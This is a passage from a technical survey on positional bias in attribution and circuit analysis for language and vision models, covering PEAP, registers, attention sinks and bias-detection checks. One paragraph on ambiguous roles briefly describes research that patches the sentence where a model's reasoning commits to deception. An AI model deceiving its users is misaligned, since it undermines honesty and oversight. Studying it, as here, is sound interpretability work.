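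To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, once by the sum of absolute scores and once after adding up positive and negative scores across positions. The two lists of the top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.1 percent. Lists from the same method on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9 percent. A similar comparison for overestimation, using the largest absolute score at any position instead of the sum, gave 17.5 percent against 3.6 percent. Merging positions changes the ranking much more than the choice of examples does.

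Summing scores over all positions is still common, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* instead scores neurons only at the final prompt token, but this misses neurons that act at earlier tokens, such as the last token of a name.

Patching the activations at all positions together measures their joint effect, which adding up separate scores does not. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching attention in layer 18 had no visible effect at any single position but a clear effect at all 34 positions together. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* found that copying the activations of the whole original prompt reversed 79 percent of the change caused by the added vectors. Copying only the answer token reversed 1 percent, and copying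 the tokens of the logic problem reversed almost nothing. The experiment didn't patch the remaining prompt tokens on their own, so it can't show whether the effect came from them or from many positions together.

### Scoring edges at each position

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which extends an earlier method called edge attribution patching. Patching millions of edges one by one would take too long, so the earlier method estimates the effect of an edge from component u to component v with a gradient:

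g ≈ (zᵤ* − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, zᵤ* is its output on a changed prompt, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the score M with respect to the input of v. This works for edges within one position, but it doesn't include edges for attention between positions, so it can't describe how information gets from "John" to the end of the prompt.

PEAP adds three edges for each attention head and each pair of positions, one each for the value, the key and the query. For position t attending to position j, it works as follows:

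- **Value:** replace the value vector at j and keep the attention weights. The head's output changes by Aₜⱼ W_O (vⱼ* − vⱼ).
- **Key:** replace the key at j and recompute the softmax. This can change all the weights in row t.
- **Query:** replace the query at t only in its score with j, and recompute the softmax.

In each case, the edge's score is the dot product of the change in the head's output and the gradient at that output. For example, if the new value would change the score by 0.8 with an attention weight of 1, and the actual weight is 0.5, the edge's score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

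A search then builds the circuit backwards from the output at the last position. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into the existing circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score. At the end, it removes components that have no path from the input.

### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

PEAP produces scores for one prompt at a time, and combining scores across prompts requires positions that mean the same thing in each prompt. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into the same sequence of labelled spans. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fall in the subject span, although they differ in length.

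The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all token-level edges between them, averaged over the prompts. The search builds the circuit from these span-level edges. To test the circuit on a prompt, the method replaces each span-level edge with the token-level edges it covers.

A person can write the schema, but Haklay and colleagues also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it:

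1. The model proposes one schema for each of three groups of five prompts.
2. It sees all 15 prompts and the three proposals, and combines them into one schema.
3. It applies this schema to the 15 prompts. A program checks that the spans are contiguous, in the right order and cover every token exactly once. If an application fails, the model gets up to two more attempts with an explanation of the error.
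4. If the schema doesn't work for at least 80 percent of the prompts, the process starts again.

In one version, the model also receives information about which tokens are important to the network under study. A token counts as important if its gradient × input score, after a softmax over the prompt, is higher than 1 divided by the number of tokens. The model is instructed to create a separate span for any role that is important in many prompts.

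The team then applied each schema to the full dataset and required valid results for at least 90 percent of the prompts. The runs they used had 92 to 100 percent valid results, but these were the best of three, and one of the other runs reached only 48 percent. Agreement with a person who applied the same schema ranged from 82 to 100 percent. The method discards invalid applications, but valid ones with wrong labels stay in the data.

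### Smaller circuits

The tests used three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 for testing it:

- **IOI**, on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B.
- **Greater-Than**, on GPT-2 only. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 41.
- **Winobias**, on Llama 3 8B. The model has to say whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The team kept the prompts in which the model followed the gender stereotype and gave the wrong answer.

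The Greater-Than task could not be used with Llama 3 8B because the model's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. The two-digit ending in the prompt was therefore unfamiliar to the model, and its accuracy was zero.

The main measure, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts for which the circuit alone predicts the same next token as the full model. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that don't distinguish positions. On Greater-Than, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

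Part of this reduction in edges comes from how edges are counted. In a circuit without positions, an edge is included at every position, so it counts 15 times in a 15-token prompt even if the model needs it only once. The reduction is still informative, because faithfulness would have fallen if the model had needed the edge at all 15 positions. But a circuit with fewer edges isn't necessarily easier to understand, since each edge now comes with one or two positions to explain.

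Schemas the model wrote with the importance scores generally did about as well as human ones. On Greater-Than, the model without these scores put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and small circuits were less faithful. Both the human schema and the one written with the scores separated the last two digits, which the comparison depends on, from the first two.

On Winobias, a second measure compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer one answer over the other. This measure dropped sharply for small circuits, which often gave the correct answer when the full model gave the stereotyped one. A circuit's fidelity to the model therefore doesn't always rise steadily with its size.

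### Position-aware circuits in 2026

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used PEAP to study how language models rate texts. They tested five models on five rating tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In 21 of the 25 model-task pairs, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating, whereas restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. For one task in Gemma 3 12B, there were about 1.46 million candidate edges.

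The original prompt had the higher rating in half of their prompt pairs, and the changed prompt did in the other half. Adding up the scores would have cancelled real effects, so they also reversed the sign of the scores for one half.

Feldhus and colleagues' alignment is weaker than the term "position-aware" suggests. The two prompts in a pair have the same length, but for most tasks they contain different sentences, so index 7 might be a noun in one and a preposition in the other. To combine pairs of different lengths, the researchers count from the end, so the rating's position is −1 in every prompt. The positions of the final question therefore match, but a score for a position inside the sentences can't be assigned to a particular grammatical role.

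Another approach uses groups of tokens instead of single positions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds up the contributions that all tokens in a group, such as the negation, make to one later position through attention. It then patches that total into the matching position of the paired prompt. The groups can have different lengths, but an effect may come from a change in the attention to the group, in the information the group supplies, or both.

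A difference between two circuits also needs further testing before it counts as a difference in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for copying rare and common tokens. The circuits had different edges but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. The study didn't distinguish token positions, so it doesn't show whether position-aware circuits would behave the same way. Position-aware circuits are selected from many more edges, so several equally good solutions seem likely.

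### When roles are ambiguous

A schema requires every prompt to have the same roles in the same order. Mary comes before John in some IOI prompts and after him in others, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with separate circuits. A single schema could cover both orders only by putting the two names into one span, which would mix the person who gives the drink with the person who receives it.

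A role can also be clearly defined but pick out tokens with different functions. One role in the IOI task is the token after the first mention of the giver. When John is the giver, this token is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went". Averaging scores for this role would combine a verb with a conjunction, the same mistake a fixed index can cause.

Wide spans make labelling easier, but they bring back cancellation. Positive and negative scores within a span still offset each other, so effects of +0.4 at "store" and −0.4 at the comma sum to zero if both tokens belong to one span. Narrow spans avoid this but may not fit all prompts. The importance scores can help decide where to divide a span, but they come from a gradient method that may favour certain positions.

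Two passages of free text may have no matching roles. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies the sentence at which a model's reasoning commits to deception, and replaces that sentence's activations with those from an honest continuation, token by token in order. If the honest sentence is too short, the remaining tokens come from further honest sentences. The paper patches the whole sentence and makes no claim about single tokens, which is reasonable because the third word of each sentence may have nothing in common. But the mismatch could disturb the model. Patching in a different deceptive sentence, aligned just as loosely, would show how much of the effect comes from honesty and how much from the mismatch.

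## How does spatial bias mislead attribution in image models?

When an attribution map shows a bright square over the sky, it is often wrong to conclude that the model used the sky. The vector at that square may contain little about the sky, and in models that combine images with text, a square can be bright simply because it is near the bottom of the picture. People tend to read these maps literally because an index in a vision transformer always refers to the same place in the image, as long as the image size stays the same, whereas an index in a text can select a verb in one prompt and half a name in the next.

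### From pixels to indices

Suppose a model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14. That gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. The model reads them row by row from the top left and turns each into a patch token. If a [CLS] token and four register tokens come first, the sequence has 261 tokens. The patch in row r and column c, both counted from 0, then has the index

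i = 5 + 16r + c

| Patch | Row, column | Index with [CLS] and four registers | Index with [CLS] only | Index among patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0, 15 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Start of the second row | 1, 0 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Next to the centre | 8, 8 | 141 | 137 | 136 |
| Bottom right | 15, 15 | 260 | 256 | 255 |

If an analyst forgets the registers, removes only index 0 and arranges the next 256 tokens in a grid, the map looks normal but is wrong. The registers fill the first four squares, and every patch shifts four squares (56 pixels) to the right, with those near the right edge wrapping to the next row. High attention to a register then looks like attention to the top-left corner.

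The location of a patch index also depends on the image size. At 448 by 448 pixels, the grid has 32 rows of 32 patches, and index 141 moves from the centre to a point one eighth of the way down and a quarter of the way across.

Vision transformers normally have no causal mask, so the patch at index 5 can draw on the whole image, unlike position 0 of a causal decoder. It is still a poor read-out position because it covers only 0.4 percent of the picture, and the corner of a photograph is often sky, wall or grass. The main objects are mostly near the centre, as *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025) notes. Even a central patch is much less accurate than [CLS]. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on single tokens from the large version of DINOv2. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000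 classes, accuracy was 85.6 percent with [CLS] and 73.3 percent with a central patch.

### High-norm patches

A common attribution map for vision transformers shows how strongly the [CLS] token attends to each patch in the last layer. These maps often outlined the main object in the original DINO model (2021), but in its successor, DINOv2, they had isolated bright spots in empty parts of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots to high-norm patches, which are patch tokens with unusually long output vectors.

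In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37 percent were longer than 150, which would be about six in a grid of 256 patches. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occur where a patch looked almost the same as its four neighbours, which usually means plain background.

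To find out what these tokens contain, the team trained a linear probe to predict a patch's position in the grid. It found the exact position for 41.7 percent of normal patches and 22.8 percent of high-norm ones, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09. A second probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, also did worse on high-norm patches. The team then classified whole images from a single randomly chosen token, either normal or high-norm. The table shows the accuracy in percent on six of the 14 datasets.

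| Dataset | [CLS] | Normal patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Birds | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Flowers | 99.7 | 59.5 | 99.6 |

A high-norm background patch was nearly as useful as [CLS] for identifying the make of a car, while a random normal patch was nearly useless. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image and discard those patches' local content.

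This misleads a reader of the [CLS] map in two ways. First, a bright spot in the sky may mean that [CLS] is collecting information about the car from there. Second, the bright spots make the rest of the map hard to see. Suppose six high-norm patches each get 10 percent of the attention, so the other 250 share 40 percent, or 0.16 percent each on average. A patch on the car with three times that average gets 0.48 percent. If the colour scale runs up to the largest value, that patch appears at less than 5 percent of full brightness. Attention rollout has the same problem.

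### Registers, trained and untrained

Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store global information. They added a few learnable tokens without image content, called registers, to the input during training and ignored them at the output. They used four registers in their main experiments, though one was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's maps. The long vectors disappeared from the patches in DINOv2, in OpenCLIP (trained on images with captions) and in DeiT-III (trained on labelled images).

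Performance on standard tasks stayed the same or improved slightly. The effect on LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, was much larger. On one collection of photographs, LOST's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP. With OpenCLIP, it also fell on the two other collections. So removing the long vectors doesn't always help patch features locate objects.

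Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register without retraining. In a version of OpenCLIP, the long vectors first appeared after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at those patches. The method works as follows:

1. Find the high-norm patches in a set of images.
2. Average each neuron's activation at those patches, in the layers up to the one where the long vectors appear.
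3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
4. In a new image, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vector then appears at the chosen token, and [CLS] attends to that token. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. The team could place the bright spots anywhere in the picture, even in the shape of a heart, without changing any pixels. This is strong evidence that the location of such a spot doesn't depend on the patch's content being useful to [CLS].

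If the chosen token is an extra one outside the image, it acts as a register. A classifier that read only this token was 84.5 percent accurate on ImageNet, the same as with a high-norm patch and slightly better than with a trained register (83.1 percent). Switching the neurons off instead of moving their activity elsewhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 percent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these high-norm vectors, but they don't have to be at any particular patch.

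### Which models need registers?

Most of the 2023 analysis concerned one very large model. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated it on several others in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. They first distinguished bright spots in the [CLS] attention map from long output vectors, which the earlier work had treated as the same thing. The two coincide in the giant DINOv2, but in the large DINOv2 some patches get very high attention without having long vectors. Filtering patches by vector length would miss them.

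Model size was also a poor predictor of high-norm patches. Small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them, and the base version of OpenCLIP was affected at least as much as the much larger "huge" version. The table shows single-token results in percent. Swin and PVT, which are hierarchical models, merge patches into larger ones as the image passes through the network and have no [CLS] token.

| Model | Exact position, normal | Exact position, high-norm | ImageNet class, normal | ImageNet class, high-norm |
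|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Swin, small | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

The giant DINOv2 shows the original pattern more clearly, with a gap of 18 points on ImageNet instead of 3. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, high-norm patches contain more global information than normal ones, but the position test hardly distinguishes the two. In PVT, the pattern is reversed.

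"High-norm" here means the longest 2 percent of vectors in each model, so every model has some by definition, even the small DINOv2, whose maps are clean. PVT's perfect score on position may have a trivial explanation. If its longest vector always occurs at the same place in the grid, a probe can learn that place without reading any spatial information from the vector.

Registers again cleaned up DINOv2's attention maps, and the published DINOv2 models with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than those without. But using the registers as an extra source of information didn't help. A classifier that read [CLS] and the average patch scored 82.3, 85.1 and 86.6 percent for the small, base and large models. Adding the four registers changed this to 82.1, 84.9 and 86.7. [CLS] and the average patch seem to already contain any global information that the registers do.

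Registers can even introduce a positional bias of their own. Some newer vision transformers encode position with a two-dimensional form of RoPE, which rotates each patch's query and key by angles that depend on its row and column. A register has no row or column. If it stays unrotated, how well it matches a patch depends partly on how far the patch has been rotated, and so on where the patch is. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, tested several ways of handling this, with these accuracies on ImageNet:

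| Registers | Small model | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Four, without rotation | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Four, rotated like the patches | 82.05 | 84.00 | 84.59 |
| Four, with their own faster rotation | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

At all three sizes, accuracy was lower with unrotated registers than with no registers. The differences are small, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of positional bias, but the first, second and last rows rank in the same order at every size. An analyst who adds a register to a model with RoPE should check that it doesn't receive more attention from some parts of the image than from others.

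### When patches match because of where they are

Only a few patches have high norms, and in DINOv2 these patches have lost information about their location. Ordinary patches can have the opposite problem, because their vectors contain information about location whatever the image shows. Registers aren't designed to remove this location information.

Suppose a patch vector has three entries, two for content and one for horizontal position. Grass on the left is (0.6, 0, 0.8), grass on the right is (0.6, 0, −0.8), and a wall on the left is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the left grass and the wall is 0.64, but between the two patches of grass it is −0.28. A similarity map for the left grass would therefore highlight the wall instead of the other grass. Without the position entry, the similarity to the wall is 0 and the similarity between the grass patches is 1.

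*Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) provided early evidence for this by comparing DINOv2 models trained with and without positional embeddings. Only the models trained with them had regular patterns in their feature maps that were unrelated to the image. The patterns also appeared when a model received the positional embeddings alone, with no image. The embeddings are therefore a likely cause of these patterns, although they may not also cause the high-norm patches.

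According to *What DINO saw* (2026), DINOv3, the next model in the series, uses RoPE, apparently to keep position out of the features, but this doesn't seem to have worked. *INSID3* (2026) compared the vector of the patch at a marked point in one image with every patch vector in another image. In DINOv3, patches at the same coordinates had high similarity even when they showed different things, especially in the background, where there is little content to outweigh position. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2.

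*AutoRASOR* (2026) examined 45 electron microscope images of textures, in which no place should be special. Averaged over the images, patches near the centre were still more similar to the central patch than distant ones were, and patches near the edge resembled the edge patch. This pattern grew stronger in later layers. Some of the similarity may be visual, since neighbouring patches of a texture can look alike, so *INSID3*'s comparison of two different images is cleaner evidence of positional bias. *What DINO saw* cites an earlier study of other features in which the positional part became less important with depth, so the trend probably differs between models.

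The position information can be partly subtracted. *DINO-KNN* (2026) describes the procedure from *INSID3*:

1. Run the model on an image of random noise. It shows no objects, so the main differences between its patch vectors should come from position. Call the matrix of these vectors F₀.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition F₀ = UΣVᵀ and take the first few columns of V as a matrix B. They are the directions that account for most of F₀.
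3. Remove these directions from the patch vectors F of any real image and rescale the result to length 1:

F̃ = norm(F(I − BBᵀ))

The matrix B needs computing only once per model. The method assumes that the model doesn't also use those directions for content, because removing them would then erase the content too. *INSID3* reports no loss of semantic structure in a test that matches parts of objects between images. Subtracting position helps when searching for similar objects, but it removes information needed to explain how a model represents that a cup is left of a plate. Wang and colleagues kept ordinary positional embeddings alongside RoPE for a related reason, because with RoPE alone their model couldn't distinguish an image from a version with the order of its patches flipped.

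Another option is to change the position encoding before training. *What DINO saw* reports less positional bias with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance increases.

### Visual attention sinks

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the image into patch vectors, which a language model processes as tokens before the question. The attention from each word to these image tokens gives a map of where the model supposedly looks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model built on Llama 2, the same few irrelevant patches get high attention for every word, whether it is "knife" or "cup". They called these patches visual attention sinks.

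These sink tokens have massive activations in the same two dimensions (1415 and 2533) as Llama 2's BOS token, and they are mostly in the background. When Kang and colleagues blocked the words from attending to them, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks' contributions, measured by the length of the weighted value vectors, were also smaller than those of other image tokens.

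The choice of layer can also mislead attribution. *SAGE* (2026) compared attention maps for three prompts about an image. The maps were nearly identical in the early and final layers but changed with the prompt in the middle layers. An analyst who reads only the last layer could conclude that the prompt doesn't affect where the model attends.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten newer models on questions about small objects whose location is known. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and got at least 100 times its equal share of the image attention. Seven models had strong sinks. In four of them, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the main text sink's key, with a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 1.00 after the team subtracted the average image key. In the other three, all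 Gemma 4 models, the similarity was lower, at 0.56 to 0.87, but still well above the values near 0 for other image tokens. When the team gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key in the four non-Gemma models with strong sinks, those tokens got 91 to 97 percent of the image attention.

The team then removed the sinks by changing only that component of their keys. The last two columns of the table show how often the most-attended image token was on the object in question.

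| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 24% | 0% | 72% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63% | 1% | 0% |

In the first three models and Qwen3-VL 4B, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the freed attention went to the text sink. The object received no more attention than before and ranked highest on the map only because the sinks were gone. Before the edit, the sinks had 29 to 77 percent of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output.

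This causes practical problems for programs that act on the map. Zhang and colleagues had the models zoom in on the most-attended region when their output became uncertain. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the region missed the object in 78 percent of cases with the original map and in 10 percent with the cleaned one. Over the 28 combinations of model and benchmark where they tried both maps, zooming improved accuracy by 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

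The same edit isn't safe in Gemma 4. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output, so high attention to a sink in Gemma 4 does reflect something the model uses.

### Are these tokens useful summaries?

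In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have been too quick to dismiss image sinks. They distinguish sinks that first arise in the language model from high-norm patches that arise in the image encoder and carry their content into the language model. In LLaVA 7B, an image typically has three to five of these patches. The patches have massive activations in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which differ from the dimensions for sinks that arise in the language model. Each patch gets about seven times as much attention as other image tokens.

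To see what image tokens contain, the team passed them through the language model without letting them exchange information, and recorded which words the model associated with each. Across 300 pictures of cats, the model associated many cat-related words with the encoder's sinks and far fewer with the other tokens. The team also asked the model 600 questions about images, giving it either only the encoder's sinks or only the other image tokens. With the sinks alone, it did well on questions about a simple image as a whole. Leaving the sinks out improved its performance on questions about details in complex images.

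This fits the single-token tests by Darcet and colleagues. It needn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who selected sinks by the language model's two dimensions and so probably masked mostly the other kind. Zhang and colleagues' questions about small objects wouldn't reveal much about global summaries either. The origin of the sinks may also vary between models. InternVL3 8B and InternVL3.5 8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks receive 2 percent of the image attention in the first and 24 percent in the second. However, *SinkPruner* (2026) removed sinks before they reached the language model and reports about 73 percent fewer sink tokens inside it.

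Some of these tokens, then, are probably useful summaries, but an attention map that shows them in their original places is still misleading. If the token for a patch of sky contains the information "cat", it can be correct to credit that token for the answer, but the map wrongly suggests that the evidence for the answer was in the sky. Such tokens should be shown beside the map, as [CLS] would be.

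BOS can't be a summary of this kind unless someone changes the causal mask, as Zhu and colleagues did.

### The bottom of the image comes last

Once the patches form a sequence, the language model treats the image much like a line of text. If 256 patches come directly before the question, the bottom-right patch is one position from its first word and the top-left patch is 256 positions away. The last patch in one row and the first patch in the next are neighbours in the sequence but lie on opposite sides of the picture.

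In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) measured spatial bias in FastV, a method that speeds up a model by discarding the image tokens that get the least attention from the last text token. When FastV discarded 75 percent of the image tokens after the third layer of a model built on Llama 2 7B, the remaining ones were on average 80.7 percent of the way down the image. An unbiased choice would average about 50 percent, and keeping exactly the bottom quarter would give 87.5 percent. The bias was weaker when FastV discarded tokens after layer 8, 16 or 24 instead.

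Endo and colleagues blame RoPE, which tends to lower attention scores between distant tokens. When they left RoPE out of the scores used to choose tokens, the bias towards the bottom went away. This supports their explanation, at least for early layers, where the bias was strongest.

Others found similar patterns:

- *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 8,910 examples from POPE, the test for invented objects, and found that FastV kept tokens near the end of the image far more often than others. It suggests this is why random selection sometimes works better.
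- *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 1,000 examples of describing pictures with 1,000 of reading text in them. The attention over image positions was almost identical within a layer.
- *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found a preference for late tokens in three pruning methods. Padding around the image made it worse, because the padding tokens had extreme activations, attracted attention and survived the pruning.
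- *ASAP* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to count cars. FastV kept the patches at the bottom and discarded the third car, which was in the distance.

*Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* found high attention at both the beginning and the end of the image tokens, so the preference isn't always for the end alone. A penalty on distance can't explain the peak at the beginning. The paper suggests that the language model carries over an attention pattern from text, where the boundaries of a passage are often important. An attention sink among the first image tokens could also produce the peak at the beginning.

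Good benchmark scores can hide this bias. With 75 percent of the image tokens gone, Endo and colleagues' model lost only 0.1 percent of its score on a test of spatial relations and 3.7 percent on counting, but it lost 42.0 percent on reading text in images and 88.9 percent on locating a described object. The team also tried removing the discarded tokens before they entered the language model, so that the surviving tokens couldn't collect information from the top of the picture, and the results were hardly any worse. Most of the questions could be answered from the bottom part of the image, so a high score didn't show that the attention weights had picked out the patches that mattered.

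## How can positional bias in an attribution be detected?

A peak at the first token looks the same on an attribution map whether the token is important, the model relies too heavily on that position, or the method favours it. To tell these apart, an analyst has to compare many inputs and deliberately change some of them. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, because the easier ones often reveal a mistake, such as reading a padding token, that would make the later ones meaningless.

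1. Print the token at the chosen index for several hundred inputs. If the list contains padding, the index is wrong. If it mixes names, verbs and commas, the index has no fixed meaning, and aligning tokens by role is safer. If it contains only BOS and the model is a causal decoder, the hidden state there is constant and there is nothing to analyse.
2. Plot the average length of the hidden state and the average attribution at each position. If both have a spike at the same place, an attention sink is the likely reason. A flat average can hide a bias when positive and negative scores cancel, so it helps to count how often each position ranks first as well.
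3. Repeat the analysis at every position. In a decoder, a probe should score at chance before the decisive word. If it does better, it is using something else, such as a link between the label and the opening words. If it fails only at the chosen position, the read-out position is probably the problem.
4. Move the same content through all positions. If the credit moves too, the attribution follows the content. If the credit stays at one index, the model or the method favours that index.
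5. Add neutral text in front. This changes each token's distance from the start but not from the end. If a peak on the first word jumps to the first neutral word, it belongs to the start of the input. If it stays on the original word, that word or its place in the sentence is the reason.
6. Run inputs without any signal, such as random words with random labels. Any regular pattern that remains comes from the model or the method.
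7. Compare the map with a baseline that knows only the position, such as the average map over other texts. If the two are nearly the same, the map contains almost no information about this particular input.
8. Run the analysis with and without BOS. If the credit at index 0 passes from BOS to the first word, it belongs to the sink and not to either token. The prediction loss needs checking too, because some models work badly without BOS and their attributions then describe a malfunction.
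9. Replace the tokens that received the most credit and measure the change in the output. If replacing them changes the output no more than replacing other tokens, the attribution is probably wrong.

Most of these checks can reveal a bias but not whether it comes from the model or the attribution method. Replacing tokens can distinguish the two sources, because it measures the model's response without using the attribution method.

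### A worked example with a cue word

In a hypothetical example, a classifier decides whether a review is positive. The test set has 1,000 sentences of 20 words, each containing the cue word "superb" once. The cue appears at each position in 50 sentences, so an attribution method that always ranked the cue first would rank each position first 50 times. Instead, index 0 ranks first 240 times and every other position 40 times.

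If the method picked positions at random, the count at index 0 would have a standard deviation of

√(1000 · 0.05 · 0.95) ≈ 6.9

The observed count is 190 above the expected 50, or about 28 standard deviations. This assumes 1,000 independent sentences. If the analyst had written only 50 sentences and moved the cue through each, the effective sample could be as small as 50, but the excess would still be about 6 standard deviations.

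The cue is at index 0 in only 50 sentences, so in at least 190 others the first word outranked a later cue. To find out why, the analyst replaces "superb" with a neutral adjective such as "recent" and records how far the score for "positive" falls. In the 190 sentences, the analyst also replaces the ordinary word at index 0. The table shows two possible results.

| Measurement | Biased method | Biased model |
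|---|---|---|
| Sentences in which index 0 ranks first | 240 | 240 |
| Fall in score, cue at index 0 replaced | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fall in score, cue at any other index replaced | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Change in score, ordinary word at index 0 replaced | 0.01 | 0.35 |

In the "biased method" column, the cue has the same effect everywhere and the ordinary first word has almost none. The model treats all positions alike, so the extra credit at index 0 comes from the method. In the "biased model" column, the effect is as uneven as the attribution. The cue has more than twice as much effect at the start, and even an ordinary first word changes the score more than a cue later in the sentence. The attribution is therefore right, and the model needs fixing.

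Without the last row, the analyst could not explain the 190 sentences. A model's strong response to a cue at index 0 does not obviously explain why it would respond to "the" there.

With only 50 sentences per position, small differences between positions can arise by chance. If the falls in score have a standard deviation of 0.14, the average at one position has a standard error of 0.02. An average fall of 0.33 at one position and 0.30 at the rest is therefore no evidence that the model is biased.

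### Data, model or method?

A biased model may have learned its bias from the training data. To check, the analyst counts how often each label occurs with the cue at each position. Suppose 90 percent of the training reviews with "superb" at index 0 are positive, compared with 60 percent of those with "superb" elsewhere. The word then predicts a positive review more reliably at index 0, and a model that gives it more weight there has learned a real pattern in its training data.

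| Label linked to position in training data | Effect of replacement | Attribution | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Even | Uneven | Method |
| No | Uneven | Uneven in the same way | Model (architecture, pre-training or random seed) |
| Yes | Uneven | Uneven in the same way | Data, through the model |
| Yes | Even | Uneven | Method, since the model ignored the link |
| Yes or no | Uneven | Even | Method, which misses a real bias in the model |

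Positional bias can have several sources at once. If the cue has twice the effect at index 0 as elsewhere but gets ten times the attribution there, both the model and the method are probably biased. A link between the cue's position and the label in the training data shows only that the model could have learned the bias from it. To confirm that it did, one can retrain the model with the cue's position balanced across labels and check whether the uneven effect disappears.

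The small networks that preferred early positions in Wu and colleagues' work were trained on balanced data, so the preference came from the architecture. In a second experiment, the training data always had the answer at the first or last position. Networks with position codes then did better when the answer was at either end than when it was in the middle, which did not happen with balanced data. A network with a causal mask but no position codes learned only the preference for the beginning. A bias found in one model may therefore not appear in another with a different architecture, even if both were trained on the same texts.

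Real texts often have links of this kind. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites a study of web search in which models favoured the beginning of documents. That study attributed this to the training method and to writers' habit of putting the main facts first. Other researchers suspect truncation, which cuts off the ends of long texts before training.

A stricter way to isolate the method is to compare two networks that behave identically by construction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) did this with pixel values. It added a constant vector m to every image and corrected the first layer's bias term to compensate:

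wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b

Both networks have the same activations, predictions and gradients, so any difference between their attributions comes from the method. Gradient × input fails this test. If a pixel has the value 3, its gradient is 2 and m is 10, its attribution is 3 × 2 = 6 in one network and (3 + 10) × 2 = 26 in the other.

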